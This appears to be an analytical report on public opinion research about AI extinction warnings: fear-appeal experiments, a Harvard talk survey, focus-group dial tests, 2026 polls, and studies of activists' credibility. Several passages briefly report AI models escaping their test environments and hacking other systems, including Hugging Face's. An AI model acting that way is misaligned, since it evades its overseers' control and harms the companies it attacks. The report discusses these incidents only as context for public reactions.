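The harm that people find most threatening may not be the one that moves them to act. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, research by Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. But people act, according to the essay, on harms that are "specific, local, fightable and immediate". Residents can object to a data centre's planning application, and the essay mentions a small town in Pennsylvania where a petition with over 1,800 signatures stopped a data centre. This fits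 the view that fear appeals need to offer a believable remedy, since most people have no comparable way to oppose autonomous weapons.

### A public talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of surveys taken before and after the event. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys.

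The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven bands, and the median is the midpoint of the band that the middle person chose, so it could move only in large steps. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same band both times.

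The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that the talk affected experts differently.

The missing control group matters less here than it does for *The Day After*, because little else is likely to have changed people's minds during an hour in a lecture hall. A bigger problem is that people gave their second estimates just after spending that hour with a speaker who argued for a high number. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to raise their estimates, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk had not persuaded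 them, the published figures overstate its effect.

The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll of voters in 2023. Agreement rose to 96% after the talk, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The survey therefore suggests that a detailed argument can raise the estimates of interested newcomers, but it can't show how the talk would affect people who would never choose to attend.

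### Dial tests with conservatives and liberals

In a dial test, listeners turn a dial to record their reactions moment by moment. The research company Engagious ran these tests in July and August 2026 with separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name a client or funder, or give the number of participants or their scores.

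The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August tests, the company replaced these warnings with a story about an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Participants who might have dismissed the danger as science fiction now found it plausible, and many were horrified.

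This fits fear appeal research, since an executive's prediction describes how severe a danger could be, while a real incident also makes the danger seem more likely. But Engagious made other changes to the script at the same time, any of which could have helped. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it openly acknowledged that the danger sounds like Hollywood.

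The most useful result for campaigners may be that first-round participants supported all six proposed measures, including government testing of AI systems and compulsory reporting of incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general. If that holds for the wider public, support for some rules doesn't depend on persuading people that AI could kill everyone. However, none of the six measures was a ban on superintelligence, which Soares argues people will support only if they believe in the extinction risk.

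### Earlier experiments

Soon after ChatGPT's release, a master's student at the University of Oxford ran what remains one of the best experiments on whether to appeal to fear or hope. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read nothing or one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The first article described only the dangers, the second stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

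The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers gave the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles could be due to chance.

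The student's analysis suggests why the hopeful article raised support for regulation at least as much as the frightening one. Readers who felt more afraid supported regulation more, but so did readers who thought regulation would work or found the article credible, and the hopeful article scored higher on both. This supports Witte's claim that people need to believe in the remedy, but not the claim that fear without a remedy backfires, because the frightening article still raised support above the control group's level. The study used only one article for each approach, so some other difference in the writing could also explain the results. The student also warned that the study had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

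In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that warns the public about existential risks, showed news articles and videos to 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten surveys of 50 people each. According to the group's *Paper Summary*, participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles did. The group did not test how long the effect lasted.

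The observatory also counted how many people became more aware of the risk, and classed anyone whose estimate fell as "no effect". If 40 people in 100 raised their estimates and another 40 lowered them, this method would give a success rate of 40% and no backfires. The average is more informative because it includes the falls.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a more sceptical test from 2024. Each person estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. One argument was a placebo, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

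In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest kept it the same. Chance could plausibly produce that gap, and the average rose by only about 1.3 points. The placebo was the third worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. Some of the change in any before-and-after survey may therefore come from people answering carelessly or forgetting their first number. Such errors probably don't account for all of the rise in the observatory's surveys or at Harvard, which was about five times as large.

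In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. Kestin also put counterarguments to Soares, but the audience's estimates rose, perhaps because Soares could reply. One reader of the AI Impacts results suggested printing a response after each counterargument, which would test this explanation.

The argument that experts take the danger seriously did worst. It gave 5% as an example of expert estimates of the chance of extinction, while the participants' own average was 24%, so some may have lowered their estimates to match. This result, like the conservatives' reaction to the company executives, is a reason to doubt that authority alone persuades people.

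### Vivid stories about AI's victims

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim and others gave statistics about many. Concern rose after every story, and slightly more after those about a single victim.

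According to the report's text, readers were more concerned by the stories about one person because they found these stories more vivid, but the caption under the chart says they found them less vivid.

The statistics support the text rather than the caption, which probably mislabels the two groups. The analysis coded single victims as 1 and statistical victims as 2, and found that moving from 1 to 2 lowered concern by 0.06 points, about 0.04 of which came through vividness. If vivid stories raise concern, the statistical stories must have been less vivid.

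The effect is very small, and none of the stories described human extinction, which would leave no survivors to tell a personal story. The most compelling story, and the only hypothetical one, was about a single victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, so campaigners can give a future danger an individual victim. The experiment measured concern, so it doesn't show that doing this would win support for a policy.

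### Results by outcome

| Outcome | Main results |
|---|---|
| Belief | Extinction headlines made catastrophe seem more possible (Hoes and Gilardi). Estimates of the risk rose by about 6 to 7 points after news items (Existential Risk Observatory) or a talk (Kestin and Soares), but by only about 1 point after short arguments (AI Impacts). |
| Worry | Concern rose after stories about AI's victims, slightly more when the story followed one person (*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*). |
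| Policy support | Frightening, hopeful and mixed articles all raised support for regulation, and the frightening one did most for a pause (Oxford). People backed specific rules whether or not they feared catastrophe (Engagious). |
| Action | Extinction did worst as a reason to act, both in a ranking (Trippenbach and colleagues) and in a randomised trial (Social Change Lab). Frightening and hopeful articles slightly strengthened intentions to read and talk about the risks (Oxford). |
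| View of the messenger | Readers found the frightening article less credible (Oxford). Warnings from company executives did not convince conservatives (Engagious). |

Most researchers who measured belief compared people's answers with their earlier answers or with those of a group that read nothing, and most found that warnings raised belief. The poor results for action come from comparisons with other warnings, so a text about extinction could move people to act and still be the least effective of the warnings tested.

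### Which studies could have detected a backfire

| Study | Boomerang effect | Fatalism | Source derogation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Not measured | Not measured |
| Oxford experiment | Yes | Partly, by asking if regulation would work | Partly, by asking if the article was credible |
| AI Impacts | Partly, by comparison with the placebo | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kestin and Soares | Partly, by recording who lowered their estimate | Not measured | Not measured |
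| Existential Risk Observatory | No, as everyone saw a warning | Not measured | Not measured |
| Vivid stories | No, as everyone read a warning | Partly, by asking if the risk seemed controllable | Not measured |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No, as people only ranked messages | Not measured | Not measured |
| Engagious | No, as every group heard a warning | Not measured | Only through participants' comments |

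The two experiments that included a group that read nothing found no boomerang effect in average beliefs about catastrophic risk. If Hoes and Gilardi's groups were equal in size, each had about 750 to 1,200 people, which gives a margin of error of at most 0.1 on d. The Oxford experiment had about 300 people per group, which gives a margin of about 0.16. Both experiments had enough people to detect a large average backfire.

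The experiments on AI warnings might not have detected a backfire confined to sceptics, like the one that the doom message appeared to cause in the 63-country climate experiment. To look for one, researchers would have to ask people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, then show a warning to only some of them and compare the sceptics who read it with the sceptics who did not.

There is even less evidence on source derogation. Readers may find an article unconvincing without thinking less of its writer, and conservatives in a focus group may have distrusted the heads of AI companies long before hearing them quoted there. To find out whether a warning reduces trust in the person who gave it, researchers would need to ask people who had and hadn't seen the warning how much they trust that person.

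None of these studies established whether warnings make people fatalistic about AI. The Harvard survey asked people to assume that companies proceed largely unimpeded, so someone who answered 70% may still believe they can be stopped. Asking for a second estimate that assumes a working international treaty would have helped distinguish alarm from fatalism. Someone whose answer fell from 70% to 10% would think a remedy exists, while someone who stayed at 70% would not expect a treaty to help.

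## Public opinion after the AI warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, people who build AI publicly issued a burst of warnings about extinction, and pollsters questioned thousands of Americans within weeks. Researchers did not choose these warnings or decide who heard them, as they would in an experiment.

### The warnings and what surrounded them

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching AI training there and at OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

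Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time two senior people still at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that senior employees were more concerned than junior ones.

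Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it. The public therefore heard about a collective remedy soon after hearing about the danger.

Surveys from before and after the September warnings provide a rough natural experiment. It is rough because other events may also have affected opinion. AI models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing had escaped their test environments, and the AI company Hugging Face had suffered a cyberattack. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had called for tools to slow automated AI development. In the week Coxon resigned, OpenAI briefed reporters about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. The midterm election campaign was also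 under way.

People who became more worried that month could have been reacting to any of these events. In the Engagious dial tests, a story about an escaped model persuaded people who had not been persuaded by warnings from company executives, so the incidents may have mattered more than the resignation.

### The same question since 2023

Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It repeated the question in November 2023, in late 2024 (a survey that MarketingProfs describes) and in spring 2026.

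| Survey | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| First survey, 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March to April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points and then recovered, all before Coxon resigned. A change of similar size in the autumn would not by itself show that the warnings had an effect. The surveys also differed, even with identical question wording. The first had only three questions, while the one in spring 2026 was a long survey about AI that also covered deepfakes, weapons and the military use of deadly force.

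The newest results come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

That comparison starts in 2023, so it can't show when concern rose among liberals. In the spring survey, 52% of Democrats were concerned. If liberals were about as concerned as Democrats then, roughly half of the rise among liberals came after that survey. But many Democrats don't call themselves liberal, and the employees' letter in July also came after the survey.

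Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% thought it would do more good than harm. These figures had changed little since a poll released on 30 March, which counts against a general collapse in how people see AI. They are weak evidence about the effect of the warnings, because someone can come to believe that AI might one day kill everyone and still find it useful in daily life.

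Worry also appears to be growing in Britain, where YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the warnings. American party loyalties and the midterms are unlikely to explain a British rise, though Britons could read about the same escaped models. On 10 September YouGov also asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". That question measures belief, so the answers would not show how many people were worried.

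### Why the totals differ so much

In 2026 polls, the share of Americans who fear extinction from AI ranged from about a quarter to three-quarters. The lowest figure comes from The Argument magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, which Jain (2026) discusses in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Politico's September poll of more than 2,000 adults, which Landymore reports, found a share near the top of the range.

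| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May to June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| YouGov, March to April | Concern that AI "will cause" the end of the human race | 45% concerned |
| Politico, September | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds at least "moderate" |
| Quinnipiac, September | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% concerned |

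Most of the 28-point gap between YouGov's 45% and Quinnipiac's 73% could come from differences in the questions rather than a rise in concern over the summer. It is much easier to agree that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause" the end of humanity. YouGov also recorded 18% as not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer.

The word "concerned" also makes the answers hard to interpret. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called YouGov's question ambiguous because it is unclear how far the answers reflect how likely people think extinction is. One person may be very concerned about a 1% chance because the loss would be so great, while another may think extinction is fairly likely but not be troubled because it seems a long way off.

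Wording affects policy support in the same way. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing development. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want development to slow but not stop. Some people who back a pause probably prefer a slowdown when a pollster offers one.

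Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The warnings can explain little of this support, because 75% in YouGov's survey the previous spring already wanted more regulation of AI, including 48% who wanted much more. As with the nuclear freeze in the 1980s, most people favoured the policy before the most dramatic warnings came.

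### Worry without salience

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

Subtracting that quarter from the 27% who expected extinction leaves about 2% of voters who also ranked AI among their top two issues. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether people treated it as a leading political issue.

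The poll's headline, that these voters "don't care", is too strong. The question recorded only two issues per person, so someone who put AI third would count as not caring. Voters may also expect extinction in the distant future, or doubt that their representatives will do anything about it. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives, and compares it to abortion. Polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022.

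Everything above predates the September warnings. On the eve of the midterms, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that on election day, 3 November, about four voters in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

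Two months after the warnings, AI was still not one of the main issues for voters, though its salience may have grown. A rise from 6% to 10%, for example, would be a large change for campaigners but would hardly show in election coverage. The escaped models also did not give voters the kind of personal experience Jain has in mind, because they harmed companies rather than ordinary voters.

People did care about AI data centres near their homes. EconoTimes cites a poll in which 72% opposed one in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of midterm voters felt the same. This fits the finding from Social Change Lab's British trial that people act on harms that are close and beatable. But residents may object to noise or electricity bills, so their opposition is poor evidence that warnings of extinction are working.

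### Denial and fatalism

Polls taken after the warnings suggest that most people did not respond with denial. Only 22% in Politico's poll thought AI posed a very small risk to humanity or none, and 25% in Quinnipiac's were unconcerned. Some of these people may have found the case weak. In Politico's poll, 26% thought AI leaders were issuing the warnings as a marketing stunt. That belief is a reason to discount the warnings, but it doesn't show that fear led anyone to look for such a reason.

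The voters who expected extinction but ranked AI low as an issue look more like the numb people Lifton described. However, someone struggling to pay for groceries can fear AI and still vote on prices.

Landymore calls the 17% who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity "quite fatalistic". Their answer is pessimistic, but they may still think a pause would prevent extinction, and so have a strong reason to want one.

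Quinnipiac's figures limit how many Americans can be fatalistic in the sense of worrying about human survival without backing a remedy. The poll found that 73% are concerned about human survival and 86% support safety standards. At most 14% can therefore be concerned and not support the standards. That leaves at least 59% who are concerned and do support them, which is at least four in five of those who are concerned.

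Some of those people may still doubt that the standards would work. Pollsters could measure fatalism directly by asking whether governments could still keep advanced AI under human control if they tried, and whether ordinary people could do anything to make governments try.

### Why the widening party gap is not yet a boomerang

In 2023 conservatives were three points more concerned than liberals about AI ending humanity, but in YouGov's latest figures liberals are 17 points more concerned. Nearly all of this shift comes from liberals, whose concern rose 19 points. Concern among conservatives fell one point, which could be chance.

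Conservatives' concern stayed at 44%, but this doesn't show what it would have been without the warnings. If news of the escaped models alone would have raised it to 50%, the warnings lowered it by six points, which is a boomerang effect. If it would have fallen to 40% as liberals took up the issue, the warnings raised it by four points.

Other things also changed between 2023 and 2026. A Republican replaced a Democrat as president, which may have made liberals less confident that the government would restrain AI companies. Some people also changed their political label. If the most worried conservatives stopped calling themselves conservative, average concern among conservatives would fall without anyone becoming less worried.

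The gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question. In spring 2026, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about AI ending humanity, a difference that could easily be chance. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending humanity in another survey, the figures were 46% and 37%. In a poll on 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap was four points in spring and 24 in September, but the September question was about AI's risks in general, and its figures include only people who gave a strong answer, so the two polls don't show whether the warnings widened the gap.

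Many Republicans also took the danger seriously after the warnings. In Politico's poll, 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. Trump voters favoured a pause over building powerful AI for its benefits by 44% to 40%, and Harris voters did so by 58% to 28%. The two groups therefore differed more over what to do than over whether the danger exists.

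Even without a boomerang effect, campaigners could have a problem if voters come to see AI safety as a liberal cause. Republican legislators would have less reason to support it, and people who take their opinions from their party might start to dismiss warnings they would once have believed. Dan Kahan describes a similar pattern with climate change.

Surveying the same people repeatedly would help to show whether this is happening. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) describes a suitable panel. Of the 1,320 adults the center surveyed between 16 June and 19 July, 1,241 had also taken part in the previous wave that winter. Another wave could show whether individual conservatives had become less concerned since the summer, or whether some had become more concerned and others less. It couldn't separate the effect of the warnings from that of other news, which would take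 a randomised experiment.

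## Whether alarming warnings turn people against the messenger

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, pollsters asked Americans mainly about the danger from AI and much less about the people warning of it. Researchers have studied hostility toward climate scientists and protesters more closely, and their results help in judging the attacks on people who warn about AI.

### Pressure, motive and group

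People may turn against a messenger because they feel pushed around, a response called reactance. They may also suspect that the speaker stands to gain from the warning or doesn't follow the advice in it, or they may dislike the speaker's party, profession or tactics. In each case they will tell a pollster that they distrust the speaker, so a trust rating alone can't show why. To find out, researchers would have to look at who reacts and what makes the hostility fade.

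| Reason for hostility | Who should react | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | People who resent being told what to do, whatever their politics | The same speaker giving the same facts without orders |
| Motive | Supporters and opponents of the cause alike | Learning that the speaker gains nothing, or gave something up |
| Group or tactics | People who already dislike that group or those tactics | Hearing the same words from someone on their own side |

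There is evidence for the last two. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (2016) reports that what people heard about a researcher's own emissions had a large effect on the researcher's credibility. The effect appeared both in people who thought climate change was important and in those who did not, as one would expect if people suspected hypocrisy.

Dislike of a group has a more one-sided effect. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* describes an experiment in which some Americans learned that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president. The news slightly lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists and considerably lowered their trust in Nature. It hardly changed Biden supporters' trust in scientists.

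Neither study used a frightening message, so a scientist who warns of catastrophe could lose trust for the same reasons even if the audience did not mind being frightened.

### Climate scientists who take a public stand

Many climate scientists worry that they will lose their reputation for objectivity if they argue for policies. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this on more than 1,200 American adults. Each participant read a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him, as one of the team explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust*.

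*Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), the publisher's announcement of the results, lists six versions of the post: a recent finding, the risks of climate change, the pros and cons of several policies, a general call for action, a call to limit emissions from coal plants, and a call to build more nuclear plants. Wilson lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear plants. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reports that even this loss was slight, and that the researchers suspected people were objecting to nuclear power rather than to advocacy.

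This is good evidence that a scientist can recommend something without losing credibility with the public, but weaker evidence about the effect of alarming statements. Participants read a short post in which Wilson promoted an interview, and never saw the interview itself. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 200 people. The margin of error on d would then be about 0.2, so the study could have missed a small loss of credibility. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the paper, said scientists should not mistake it for "a green light" to say anything they liked.

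Conservatives rated Wilson as less credible whether or not he advocated anything. If a survey had asked them about him only after he called for action, the call would have seemed to cause their distrust, even though they already distrusted him.

The results also suggest that a demand's popularity matters. Most Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies, while fewer than a third want companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate them. A scientist who calls for standards probably risks less backlash than one who calls for a halt, even if both describe the danger in the same words.

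### Scientists who protest

Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) later tested stronger forms of activism in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*. They asked Americans to read profiles of two environmental scientists, one of them an activist, and rate both. In the first study, with 491 people, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave interviews and public lectures. In the second, with 636 people, police had arrested the activist for helping to block trains, while the other scientist only taught and did research.

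| Rating | Activist | Non-activist | Size of the difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rallies: competence (1 to 7) | 5.44 | 5.65 | 0.15 |
| Rallies: hypocrisy (1 to 7) | 2.95 | 2.77 | 0.10 |
| Rallies: agreement with the scientist's comments (1 to 7) | 5.35 | 5.43 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Arrest: trust in expertise (1 to 7) | 5.42 | 6.24 | 0.63 |
| Arrest: credibility of findings (0 to 10) | 6.71 | 8.15 | 0.54 |
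| Arrest: trust in the scientist's field (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.52 | 0.25 |
| Arrest: reader's intention to act (0 to 10) | 6.31 | 6.99 | 0.23 |

Going to rallies barely lowered readers' opinion of the scientist, and they agreed about equally with the activist's comments and the other scientist's. The arrest lowered their opinion much more, and they also thought somewhat less of other scientists in the field. But readers didn't reject even the arrested scientist, who scored well above the middle of every scale.

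Some of the damage to the arrested scientist's image may have come from an alarming appeal rather than the arrest. That scientist's profile ended by saying that he or she was urging people "to take drastic action" to avoid the worst consequences of climate change, while the other profile contained no such appeal. Readers could therefore have reacted to the lawbreaking, the pressure or the alarm. In the first study, the non-activist also described himself or herself as "a neutral expert", which may have widened the gap in perceived competence.

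Thürmer and colleagues found that people who generally resent rules and advice did not judge the rally-goer more harshly than others did, which counts against reactance as the explanation. However, the rally-goer hadn't told readers to do anything, and the team dropped this measure before the study in which the activist demanded drastic action. The arrest did more damage among people on the right and those who trusted science less, as we would expect if the cause were dislike of a group.

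In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) tested how 2,856 Americans responded to scientists' involvement in protests against oil and gas drilling. They found, more reassuringly, that a scientist who joined a protest was no less credible than one who only endorsed it. But they did not ask people to rate a scientist who did neither, so joining and endorsing may have reduced credibility equally. The scientist's involvement also failed to achieve the protest's aim of reducing public support for drilling.

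### Disruptive protest and its moderate allies

Protesters often accept that the public will dislike them, and hope to help their cause anyway. According to the theory of the radical flank effect, an extreme group changes how people see moderate groups with similar aims, and may either make them look reasonable by comparison or damage them by association.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. In the climate experiment, everyone first read about an invented group called Climate Action Today. The researchers varied two things about it:

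- its tactics, which were either peaceful marches and teaching events, or damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars
- its agenda, which was either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year

Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, Global Warming Warning. Support for this group averaged 73 out of 100 among people who had read about the stone-throwers and 69 among those who had read about the marchers. Willingness to act on the group's behalf was also higher among those who had read about the stone-throwers, at 53 compared with 49. These effects are small (d was about 0.14 for support). Support for climate policies did not fall.

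An extreme agenda greatly reduced support for the extreme group but made no difference to support for the moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, a demand to end all human use of animals reduced support for the group making it by 1.9 points, about twice as much as violent or disruptive tactics did. AI campaigners such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares combine a drastic demand, a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with peaceful methods. Based on these results, they may lose support without increasing support for moderate groups.

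The design probably favoured a helpful effect because participants read about one group straight after the other, which invites comparison. In real campaigns, an opponent may also try to convince the public that the two groups are the same.

Social Change Lab looked for the same effect during a real campaign. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. YouGov questioned 1,415 people just before the protests and again just after. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support grew more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. In Grist, James Ozden, a co-author of the study, compared the effect to "a good-cop, bad-cop approach". Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the study in 2024, but the figures given here come from the lab's earlier account.

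There was no control group, and a United Nations climate summit held at the same time could have made people notice both organisations. The lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil should then also have been linked to support for climate policies, and it found no such link. That is a reasonable argument, but people who follow the news closely may differ from others in ways that affect their view of an organisation more than their view of climate policies.

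Researchers disagree about whether disruptive protest hurts the cause as well as the protesters. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments, on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion, in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which extreme tactics hurt the activists' image without reducing support for the wider climate movement.

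In *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (University of Copenhagen, 2025), Clara Vandeweerdt describes an experiment in Denmark and Britain in which some people read a news article about a disruptive protest. They were 10% to 19% more likely than a control group to name climate change as a major issue, but their general concern about the climate did not change. Those who read about activists blocking a road to stop new motorways became slightly more favourable to new motorways, which is a boomerang effect on the activists' demand. Activists who care most about one particular law have more reason to worry about this effect than those who mainly want people to pay attention.

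### How a press campaign can supply the hostility

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) examined Just Stop Oil's whole three-year campaign in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*. Only 16% of the British public viewed the group favourably, with 33% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservatives doing so. Yet the share of people worried about climate change hardly moved, so disliking the group did not lead the public to dismiss the danger.

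Much of what people knew about Just Stop Oil came from newspapers that opposed it. Between March 2023 and March 2025, 1,353 articles that mentioned the group used the term "eco-zealots", more than half of them in the Daily Mail. In a small survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted, an end to new oil and gas licences.

The Daily Mail evidently did not object to lawbreaking itself. When other protesters sawed down cameras that enforced a charge on polluting cars in London, the paper called them "vigilantes" and quoted people who admired them. Politicians also found Just Stop Oil's unpopularity useful. Grant Shapps, then the Conservative energy secretary, called the Labour Party "the political wing of Just Stop Oil" while defending new licences.

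This makes it hard to tell from a low approval rating how the public reacted to the protests themselves, because some people surely resented the traffic jams, while others had only read coverage that portrayed the protesters as zealots.

### The charge that extinction warnings are advertising

Critics of AI warnings mainly question the motives behind them. The strongest form of their argument does not require anyone to be lying. Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, notes that AI companies have spent enormous sums on a technology with no proven business model yet, and that OpenAI and Anthropic hope to sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars. He argues that investors will pay that much only for something extraordinarily powerful. A technology that could end civilisation "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf", he writes, and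 nothing sounds more powerful to investors.

A sincere warning can therefore raise a company's value. Coxon wrote that his fear was "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio replies that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, a post on his technology blog, adds that if the head of one company says its models could cause extinction and a rival stays silent, the rival's models look weaker. He also thinks companies would have disputed Coxon's claims if they had thought them bad for business.

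But many of the people giving these warnings do not sell AI. Philip Ball, who is hostile to the warnings, names several such people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. Coxon also gave up his job. Yudkowsky and Soares work for a nonprofit and want governments to ban the product that the companies are trying to build.

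Ball answers that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years, drawing on old stories about intelligent machines, so that even independent people now repeat its story. Bostrom's book is hard to fit into that account because it came out before most of the industry's current leaders had anything to sell.

The reply doesn't refute all of Serazio's argument, because a company can profit from an outsider's warning. But the company would lose money if the warning led to a ban, a pause or expensive safety tests. Listeners can better judge a speaker's motive by what the speaker asks for. They have good reason to be suspicious of an executive who says that AI could kill everyone and then opposes binding rules, but the same suspicion makes little sense when the speaker wants the company shut down.

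People outside the companies can have other motives. Hamiel suspects some of them of exaggerating to please an audience, and cites the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Authors do want their books to sell, but a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a claim is false. A weapons manufacturer may advertise how many people its bomb can kill, and the figure may still be accurate.

### The attacks on Coxon and the word "doomer"

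Coxon's critics attacked his experience as well as his argument. Ball, writing in Prospect, called him "a junior researcher" and said he and his former colleague Evan Hubinger might be "mere foot soldiers". In her newsletter article *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) stressed reports that he had worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. Hamiel wrote that he was "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory".

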